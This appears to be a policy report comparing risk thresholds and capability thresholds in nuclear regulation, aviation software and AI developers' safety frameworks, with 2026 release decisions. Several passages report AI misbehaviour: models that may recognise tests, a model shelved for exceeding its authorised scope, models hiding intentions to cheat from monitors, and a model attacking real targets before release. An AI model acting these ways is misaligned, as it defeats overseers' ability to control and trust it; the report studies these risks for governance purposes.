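American nuclear regulators approved reactors for decades without a numerical limit on risk. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that in the 1950s nobody knew how to estimate the probability of a reactor accident. Regulators instead made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and judged whether a plant could withstand them, without directly addressing how much risk was acceptable. Analysts had no method for estimating the risk of these reactors until 1975, and the NRC began developing safety goals after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

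In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a trial set of goals that used coal as the benchmark for cancer deaths. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power and a goal of fewer than 2.

The committee also proposed limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor, including a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. A separate limit covered the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radioactive material. The committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than its goal, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures were hard to assess. A containment building that can hold the radioactive material after a melt makes the plant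 safer even if nobody can prove that melts are rarer.

The NRC adopted its final policy in 1986, with two numerical goals for people living near a plant. Their risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other causes. For the US population, these limits are about 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death and 2 in a million per year for fatal cancer.

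To compare a plant with these goals directly, an analyst has to follow each possible accident from the first equipment failure to the escape of radioactive material, then predict the weather, the evacuation and the doses people receive. Each stage adds uncertainty, so the NRC mostly uses two measures from earlier in the chain. Core damage frequency is how often the reactor's fuel would overheat and be seriously damaged. Large early release frequency is how often a major release would happen before people nearby could get away. The NRC's benchmark values are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release.

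Dividing the health goals by these values shows what has to be true for the substitutes to work:

- **Prompt deaths:** (5 in 10 million) ÷ (1 in 100,000) = 5%. A plant at the large-release benchmark meets the goal if such a release has no more than a 5% chance of killing the average person nearby.
- **Cancer deaths:** (2 in a million) ÷ (1 in 10,000) = 2%. A plant at the core-damage benchmark meets the goal if core damage has no more than a 2% chance of giving the average person nearby a fatal cancer.

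Engineers can check these percentages for a particular kind of reactor and site. If the percentages hold, staff can use the simpler measures without repeating the whole health calculation.

### How the nuclear goals affect decisions

The safety goals do not bind plant owners directly. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a paper by the NRC's executive director, explains that the policy was not a regulation but influenced the guidelines for backfits, the improvements that the NRC requires at existing plants. The NRC can use the goals to judge whether a new requirement would reduce risk enough to be worth imposing. Plant staff then follow the requirement without having to compare anything with the original health goals.

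The commissioners wanted to keep this flexibility. When NRC staff planned a revision in 1998, the commissioners warned them that too many numerical guidelines would make the policy "overly prescriptive" (NRC, 1999). The staff were also considering whether to make core damage frequency, which served as a substitute for public risk, a fundamental goal in its own right.

Owners also propose changes, such as testing a pump less often or keeping a backup generator out of service for longer. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, sets out how much extra risk such a change may add per reactor-year:

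| | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Normally acceptable | Increase below 1 in a million | Increase below 1 in 10 million |
| Acceptable only if the plant's total risk is low enough | Increase of 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, with a total below 1 in 10,000 | Increase of 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, with a total below 1 in 100,000 |
| Normally unacceptable | Increase above 1 in 100,000 | Increase above 1 in a million |

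The NRC could approve a change that raises the core damage frequency by 3 in a million at a plant with a total of 5 in 100,000, but would normally refuse the same change at a plant with a total of 2 in 10,000. Considering both the increase and the total avoids the weakness of limiting only the increase, which would treat the two plants alike. An AI regulator could also consider both by allowing smaller increases as the total risk from all models rises.

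These figures are only part of the NRC's decision. The owner also has to show that the plant would keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection. The NRC can reject a change that relies too heavily on a single safeguard, even if its risk figures are acceptable.

### Aircraft hardware and software

Koessler and colleagues cite the American limit for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely, which is one in a billion (10<sup>-9</sup>) per flight-hour. Regulators based this figure on past accidents. Planes had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that a plane had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the acceptable risk:

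(1 in a million) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

Engineers can often show that a hardware design meets this limit by combining the measured failure rates of its parts. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

This does not work for software because programs do not wear out. A program fails when it encounters a situation its designers handled wrongly, and two computers running the same program will fail in the same way. Testing the whole program long enough to measure such a low failure rate isn't practical either.

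Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly show that software meets very low limits on failure rates. If a program fails once in a billion hours on average, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e<sup>−t/1,000,000,000</sup>. This chance falls to 5% at about 3 billion hours, so testers would need that many hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a billion hours. This would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on 1,000 computers, and the testers would have to start again if they found a fault and changed the program.

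Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of the same program, so that one version could take over when another failed. The combined failure rate would be very low if the versions failed independently. But different programmers often make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a program, and testers would need an impractical amount of time to rule out such shared failures.

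Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked how much confidence a perfect test record should give. If testers start with no other information, and a program has run for *t* hours without failing, its chance of running for another *s* hours is roughly:

t ÷ (t + s)

If a program runs for 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 10,000 hours. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, testers would need a billion hours of failure-free tests. Other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record with similar programs, can add confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that none of it was strong enough to support a figure like one failure in a billion hours.

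Regulators judge how a company develops its aircraft software instead of requiring a measured failure rate. The company first works out how serious each possible failure would be. Under the industry standard DO-178C, software that could cause a catastrophic failure gets level A, the strictest development assurance level, and software that could not affect safety gets level E. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level A, they have to trace the code back to written requirements and show that each condition in a decision in the code can affect the result by itself.

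Nobody has shown that this work achieves a failure rate of one in a billion. The level determines how much care the developers must take, and regulators rely on experience and judgement to decide that this much care will be enough. An AI developer does something similar when it requires certain safeguards above a capability threshold without estimating how much risk would remain.

### Is indirect use uncommon?

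These cases suggest that Koessler and colleagues draw the contrast too sharply, though three cases can't show how common indirect use is across industries. Their description fits the decision to launch a rocket, but not the flight safety limits or the software levels, which engineers apply without making a new estimate of public risk. Regulators tend to switch from direct to indirect use within the same system when the calculation becomes too slow or uncertain.

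In the nuclear case, a limit on core damage frequency is still a risk threshold because it limits the probability of a harmful event, though that event comes earlier in the chain than a death. An owner who proposes a change has to estimate the frequency again and compare it with the guide. The threshold is therefore applied directly to core damage but indirectly to health risks. A capability threshold doesn't include a probability, so aircraft software levels are a closer comparison to it than the nuclear limit is.

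The NRC replaced one probability with another that was easier to calculate, and it could check the relationship between them. An AI developer makes a much larger jump when it replaces a probability of mass death with a biology test score, which limits how much the nuclear precedent supports capability thresholds.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers have far less relevant operating history than the Air Force, which had thousands of launches to learn from before it loosened its limit. AI companies often replace a model within months. Testing cannot fill this gap, because a model that behaves safely in all of 10,000 test runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million uses a day, that could mean 300 daily failures, even if the tests perfectly resembled real use.

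Developers can still learn from each release. Under the eCFR launch rule, an operator must compare data from each flight with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistencies before the next flight. The company in the worked example could do the same with its assumption that criminals would get useful help in 10% of attempted attacks. If it found evidence that the share was 20%, it would have to correct its estimate before releasing another model.

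AI designs are also less stable. The NRC's substitute measures work best for a familiar type of reactor. Some advanced reactors use liquid fuel, so "core damage" has no clear equivalent, and analysts must return to comparing accident frequency with the radiation doses the accidents would cause. Capability thresholds can similarly lose their meaning when a new kind of AI system reaches the same result through different abilities. The launch rule's approach to new rockets is more useful here, since it starts with the record of similar vehicles and then gives more weight to the new rocket's own flights. A developer could treat a new model as cautiously as its most dangerous close relative until it had better evidence, though a much more capable model might have no close relative.

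Physical boundaries make risk easier to calculate in these older industries than in AI. A launch operator can clear people from the area under the flight path, whereas an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world. A developer can create a partial boundary by giving access only to customers whose identities it has checked, but it loses that boundary if it publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

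The biggest difference between equipment failure and deliberate misuse is that criminals look for ways around safeguards, so past failure rates are a useful guide for rockets and pumps but less so for misuse. The NRC's 1986 policy left sabotage out of its safety goals because the agency had no basis for measuring the risk. Nuclear plants instead have to defend against a specified attacking force, called the design basis threat, without an estimate of how likely such an attack is. An AI developer could likewise specify an attacker's skill, time and money and require its safeguards to withstand that attacker. This would give the developer a testable standard for deliberate misuse, but it still couldn't say how much risk remained from attackers with greater resources.

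## What AI developers' frameworks do in practice

Developers use words like "risk", "threshold" and "acceptable" so differently in their safety frameworks that the headings rarely show how a company will decide on a release. Five questions make the frameworks easier to compare:

1. What quantity does the company limit? It could be a model's abilities, its behaviour, the severity of a harm or an estimate of risk.
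2. Does the company say how likely a harm may be? Without a likelihood, it has no risk threshold.
3. Which decisions does the limit control? A limit on releases may leave training and internal use untouched.
4. What happens when a model crosses the limit? The company might stop, add safeguards or hold a review.
5. Where does somebody judge the risk? A company that writes only capability thresholds still needs someone to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

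The table applies these questions to five companies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April 2026. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times, most recently with version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

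The entries for Meta and xAI, and some of the details for OpenAI, come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Meta and xAI may have changed their frameworks since that audit.

| Company | What it limits | Likelihood stated? | Decisions controlled | On crossing | Where someone judges the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment | No | Mainly release, plus high-risk internal use in the last area | Safeguards and a review, with a safety case at the higher levels | Reviewers decide whether residual risk is "acceptable" |
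| Anthropic | Abilities or uses in four areas, alongside overall risk | No | Development and deployment | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, which can be weaker than those it recommends for the industry | Two executives decide whether the benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | Abilities in three areas, at "High" and "Critical" levels | No | Release, and development at Critical | Stronger safeguards, with a commitment to halt development at Critical | Staff decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
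| Meta | Abilities that would enable listed catastrophes | No | Development and release | Safeguards, or a stop if they fail | Staff decide whether the remaining risk is "moderate" |
| xAI | Misuse that causes over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No | Continued operation of a system | xAI "may" shut the system down temporarily | Staff decide whether the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

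None of the five frameworks states a likelihood, so none has a full risk threshold. Each uses a word such as "acceptable" or "moderate" instead of a number. xAI gives the clearest figure for severity, "over 100 deaths", but without a likelihood, a company could read it as ruling out even a one-in-a-million chance of such an attack or as allowing a one-in-ten chance.

xAI also shows why it matters which version is in force. As Stelling and colleagues note, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework it published the next month had no such thresholds.

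A company may also have more than one framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The newer framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework's three areas don't cover all of these.

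### An audit against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks of 12 companies that had signed the Seoul pledge. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gave a reason and supporting quotations for each score. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results.

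The scores were based only on the text of each framework, not on what the company did. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. A company could therefore score well even if it broke its promises, and good internal practices did not make up for a vague document.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that followed the best practice found on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

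Companies received some of their lowest marks for setting a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk they will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while the other nine companies scored less than 10%. The companies did much better at describing the harms they wanted to avoid than at stating what probability of those harms they would accept. Meta scored 75% for describing catastrophic outcomes in each area, but no company scored more than 10% for defining its tolerance by both severity and probability. OpenAI got that 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

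Without a risk tolerance, it is hard to determine how effective safeguards must be. No company in the audit scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. In the worked example, the company calculated from its risk limit that its safeguards had to prevent all but about 10% of criminal attempts from getting useful help. No company in the audit showed in advance that its capability thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk below a stated limit.

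The auditors have a stake in the benchmark. All six did the work at SaferAI, which also built the cyber risk models described earlier. They took the criteria from a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the six. The auditors disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

The benchmark also assumes that a good framework states the probability and severity of harm it would accept. A company that considers such figures too unreliable to publish therefore loses marks, regardless of its other practices. The overall ranking depends on choices like these. AI Lab Watch, which scores companies on more than the text of their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

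Anyone can check whether a framework states a risk limit as a probability, and the current frameworks from Google and Anthropic still do not. Other scores the auditors gave are out of date. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. They also criticised Google for having no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk, and Google has since added a process for this, though it still gives no number.

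### Google's framework step by step

Google first identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then sets its "Critical Capability Levels" at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. This approach starts from which harms are possible rather than how likely they are, a pattern Koessler and colleagues observed among developers in 2024.

Some of Google's definitions refer to likelihood indirectly. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a model that made a disaster possible but extremely unlikely might not reach that level. Google does not say how much expected harm counts as severe, so two evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a model had reached it.

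In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added two lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to work out its circumstances and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this second level if Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

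A new model then goes through the following process:

1. Before the first external release, staff test the model's dangerous abilities. They try to give it tools and computing power similar to those that people would use in the scenarios Google is worried about. Google may skip this assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.
2. Staff check whether the model has reached an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below each critical level. If it has, they assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response.
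3. If the model has reached none of the tracked or critical levels, Google deems its risk acceptable.
4. If the model has reached a level for misuse, staff build safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk. At a critical level they also write a safety case.
5. Reviewers decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. If they decide that it is, and security for the model's weights is adequate, Google may release the model.

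Google therefore uses the capability levels to decide which models to test directly for residual risk. A model below all of the levels passes without anyone estimating its risk. The test is qualitative because Google has not published a limit to compare the result with.

In the fourth step, Google may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and how much harm resulted. These resemble the factors in the worked example, where the added risk depended on the number of attempted attacks and the share that got useful help. If attempts became more common, Google could demand stronger safeguards for a model above the capability level. It would not necessarily reassess a model below the level, even if the rise in attempts had made that model too dangerous as well.

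Google may also consider what other public models offer. If another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk. But it defines its misuse levels against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach a critical level because AI has made attacks much easier, then pass the final test because other companies' models already make them much easier. Google thus uses both the pre-AI and post-AI baselines discussed earlier, but only the post-AI baseline can affect whether the model passes the final test.

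The security rules are similarly flexible. Google recommends a level of protection against theft for each critical level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. A model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost should get level 4, which requires exceptional protection. But Google can accept less if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies do for similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights are greater than the risks.

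Google may also move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive. But Google would be changing the threshold just when a model had reached it, so outsiders would need to see the evidence for the change.

For misuse, Google requires the safeguards in step 4 only before external release, not before internal use or further development. It considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by staff. Models that reach the levels for AI research or misalignment also need a review before high-risk internal use. A model dangerous only because of its cyber abilities would not automatically get this review, although OpenAI's July incident showed that such a model can attack real targets before release.

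### How Anthropic moved towards overall judgements of risk

Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold, if it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model needed no stronger ones. Once staff had determined the model's capability level, the policy specified which standard of safeguards it needed.

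In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, so that it would not have to rely on the capability finding alone.

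Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. The current version still has capability thresholds, which cover:

- helping people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- being able to carry out sabotage while working with extensive access in high-stakes settings
- automating or dramatically accelerating research, with AI research as the initial focus

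Anthropic now gives two sets of measures for each threshold. One is a recommendation for the whole industry, usually that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. The other is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do. For known weapons, Anthropic expects its existing protections to meet the recommendation. For automated research, the recommendation includes protection against the most capable states and against the company's own chief executive. In its own plan, Anthropic promises security research, extensive logging and tests of its models, but does not guarantee that it will reach that standard.

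Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on many companies. If it paused to add safeguards while less careful developers continued, the world might end up less safe. It still commits to delaying development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. It also commits to delaying if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This delay would last until Anthropic's own measures reduced risk at least as much as its competitors' measures. In other cases, the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

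Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report covering its public models and some internal ones. For each main threat, it must assess the absolute risk left after safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

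Capability thresholds previously determined which safeguards a model needed, but they are now one source of evidence for a wider judgement. The new approach resembles direct use because the company assesses residual risk, but again it has published no limit on that risk. Anthropic has also dropped the figures it used in 2023 to describe a catastrophe and now refers to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

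The timing of Anthropic's risk reporting also differs from that of a release gate. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report for each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Outsiders may therefore read the analysis of some internal models only after staff have started using those models.

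Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of an overall judgement. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is an argument from capability, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others concern the models' tendencies, such as the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Still others concern the safeguards that would limit the damage.

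The report's headline claims use words where a risk model would use numbers. Undetected pervasive misalignment is described as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Suppose a reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, and assumes that such misalignment would always cause a catastrophe unless the safeguards worked. The chance of catastrophe is then 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. A second reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% but otherwise agrees gets 2%. If the company had a limit of 1%, the first reader would conclude that the risk was within it, and the second would conclude that it was not.

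Anthropic supports its judgement of "very unlikely" with four pieces of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Combining them strengthens the case only to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, both the behaviour tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading.

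According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk assessment but agreed that the risk was low. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed the extra transparency but noted that the reports still largely depend on what the company says about itself. GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

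The capability thresholds have kept changing. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July. AI can now cross the threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. For example, if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency used to grow ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold a year. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI tools would not meet this test if they only prevented a slowdown, even if progress would have been much slower without them. The company explained the revision and admitted that the threshold had proved difficult to define.

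### Three decisions in September 2026

Three decisions within a month show how little a capability level alone can tell outsiders about what a company will do.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

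Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI used a capability threshold, the Critical level, to decide that Astra needed stronger safeguards, even though nobody had published an estimate of how many attacks the model might cause. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe. Reaching the Critical level did not by itself prohibit release, which depended on a judgement that the restrictions were good enough.

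Limiting access also changed the release whose risk OpenAI had to judge, as the customer checks did in the worked example. But OpenAI had no published numerical target, so outsiders could see that it had reduced the risk but not whether the reduction was enough. The safeguards also added substantial computing overhead, which Constantin put at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, Anthropic reported findings about dangerous capabilities and rated misalignment risk "low". For misalignment, this overall rating mattered more than any single capability threshold. It reflected what the model could do, what it tended to do and how well Anthropic could monitor it.

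This rating is closer to a risk estimate than OpenAI's Critical label is, because it accounts for safeguards and behaviour. But "low" describes the risk without setting a limit on it. Anthropic's policy does not prohibit releasing a model rated "moderate", so the rating could inform the decision without determining it.

OpenAI's other decision concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI named Astra as one of the models it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

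OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market because the model tended to exceed its instructions. The company was applying a standard of behaviour, which concerns what a model tends to do with its abilities, rather than a risk or capability threshold. High capability alone was not enough to block a release, since OpenAI had released a model at its highest capability level a few weeks earlier.

A developer could link a standard of behaviour to a risk threshold more easily than it could link a capability threshold to one, because a rate of misbehaviour is already a likelihood. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 1 in 10,000 tasks, customers give it a million tasks a day, and 1 in 10 million of these failures causes a disaster. The model would fail 100 times a day, with about a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster each year. The developer could compare that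 chance with its risk threshold and work out how much the failure rate had to fall.

The company would still have to measure the rate, which at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 30,000 realistic test runs without a failure. The model might behave better in tests than in real use, so the company would also need evidence from monitoring real use. OpenAI now monitors most internal and external deployments of its frontier models.

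### Changes since October 2026

Since October, both companies have focused more on decisions made before release. OpenAI now judges at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. It relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, then more on the model's good behaviour as the model gains access to real systems. It also tests how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. A model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

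*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out Anthropic's latest voluntary measures and its proposals for legislation. The company had delayed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training began, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

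This was a gate on training, but the company appears to have chosen it voluntarily, not because a model had crossed a published limit. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in November. The article is AI-written and based on the report's headline and introduction, so it is weak evidence that a threshold in the policy had any effect.

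OpenAI proposed common capability limits for all developers, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by combining perplexity with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, while one that always gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5.

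Like training compute, perplexity is a single number that developers can track as models improve, but it does not directly show whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

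OpenAI proposed that the safety criteria for the first limit focus on whether developers can still monitor their models, which OpenAI has found harder as capabilities increase. This condition would be more specific than "acceptable" risk. But meeting it would show only that a developer could probably detect dangerous behaviour, and the developer would still have to decide how much of that behaviour to tolerate.

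## Choosing between direct and indirect use, or combining them

Direct and indirect use both depend on an uncertain risk estimate. A developer using risk thresholds directly makes this estimate before each release, while one using them indirectly makes it when setting a capability threshold. The choice between them affects how long a release decision takes, which mistakes are likely, and who has an opportunity to skew the result.

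### Advantages and costs for a developer

The main argument for direct use is that the developer bases its decision on the harm it wants to prevent, and can consider who will get access and with which safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues add that a developer has trouble justifying or calibrating safeguards tied to a model's capability rather than to a concrete way people could get hurt.

The drawback is that staff must argue about the number of attempted attacks again at every release, and nobody can settle the argument. Those who want to release the model can defend a figure of 10 a year, and those who don't can defend 40.

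With indirect use, the company argues about risk earlier, when no release depends on the outcome. Staff can then check, for example, whether the model completes 10-hour hacking tasks, and they know months ahead which safeguards they may need. But they may be testing the wrong thing. A model could fail every 10-hour task and still write phishing emails that double criminals' success. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, partly because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. That helps only if the measured capability tracks the harm, and in biology, novices' large gains on computer-based tasks did not carry over to the laboratory.

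Indirect use is usually faster. SaferAI's expert study of a single ransomware scenario took eight weeks, while OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level.

A developer that uses a risk threshold directly only has to re-estimate the factors that depend on the model each time. It can keep its figures for attackers and damage until there is new evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probabilities that a computer can recalculate when one input changes. Indirect use is fast only if the developer relies on quick tests instead of laboratory trials.

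Direct use makes it easier to compare different dangers. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company can state its risk limits in a common unit and so spend its safety budget consistently. In earlier examples, one limit allowed 1 percentage point of added risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack, and another allowed 0.2 points of added risk of a major outbreak. If the outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage, its limit accepts $2 billion of expected damage a year, 200 times the $10 million accepted for the cyberattack, even though the added probability it allows is five times lower. A company that looked only at its two capability thresholds, 10-hour hacking tasks and success by 15% of novices, could not detect this mismatch.

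Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit by estimating its risks without setting any limits. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision when people use them to compare different kinds of risk, and that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to put into numbers. These are good reasons to ignore small differences between estimates, but a 200-fold difference is probably large enough to act on.

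Direct use also lets a developer respond faster, because its next risk estimate can include the latest evidence about attackers and defences, while a capability threshold stays the same until somebody revises it. But if the developer estimates risk only before a release, and releases nothing for six months, it will not notice during that time if a model already on sale becomes more dangerous. Both approaches need a schedule for reviewing old decisions.

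### Where the pressure for a convenient answer falls

Holding back a model hurts a developer commercially. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that its September pause in training came at "a real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in 2024 expected such pressure to matter. They agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (an average of 1.54 on the scale from −2 to 2, the second-highest of 98 statements), and that companies may downplay risks to stay within them (1.44).

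Fixing the risk limit in advance stops a company from loosening it afterwards, but Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

A company can get a risk estimate below its limit without anyone lying, even when the true risk is above it, by commissioning several estimates and using the lowest. Suppose a model adds 1.5 points of risk and the limit is 1 point. Suppose also, as in the direct-use example, that nine in ten honest estimates fall within about a factor of three of the true value. A single estimate then has about a 28% chance of falling below the limit. With five independent estimates, the chance that the lowest falls below it is about 81%.

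Shifting the pressure from the limit to the estimate is still an improvement, because outsiders can check an estimate more easily. They can use evidence to show that criminals make more than ten attempts a year, but not that 3 points of risk is unacceptable.

With direct use, the pressure is greatest just before a release, when everyone can see what the estimate needs to be. With indirect use, it is spread over several decisions:

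- When the company sets the capability threshold, a low estimate of the risk at each level of ability makes the threshold looser, and the error affects every later model.
- When staff test a model, they can get a low score by giving it poor tools, few attempts or little time.
- If the model crosses the threshold, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.
- If the threshold becomes inconvenient, the company can rewrite it.

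Basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds would give outsiders a standard for judging these decisions. Survey respondents from the private sector were roughly neutral about doing so (−0.08), while other respondents were moderately in favour (0.70).

### Separate assessors and outside reviewers

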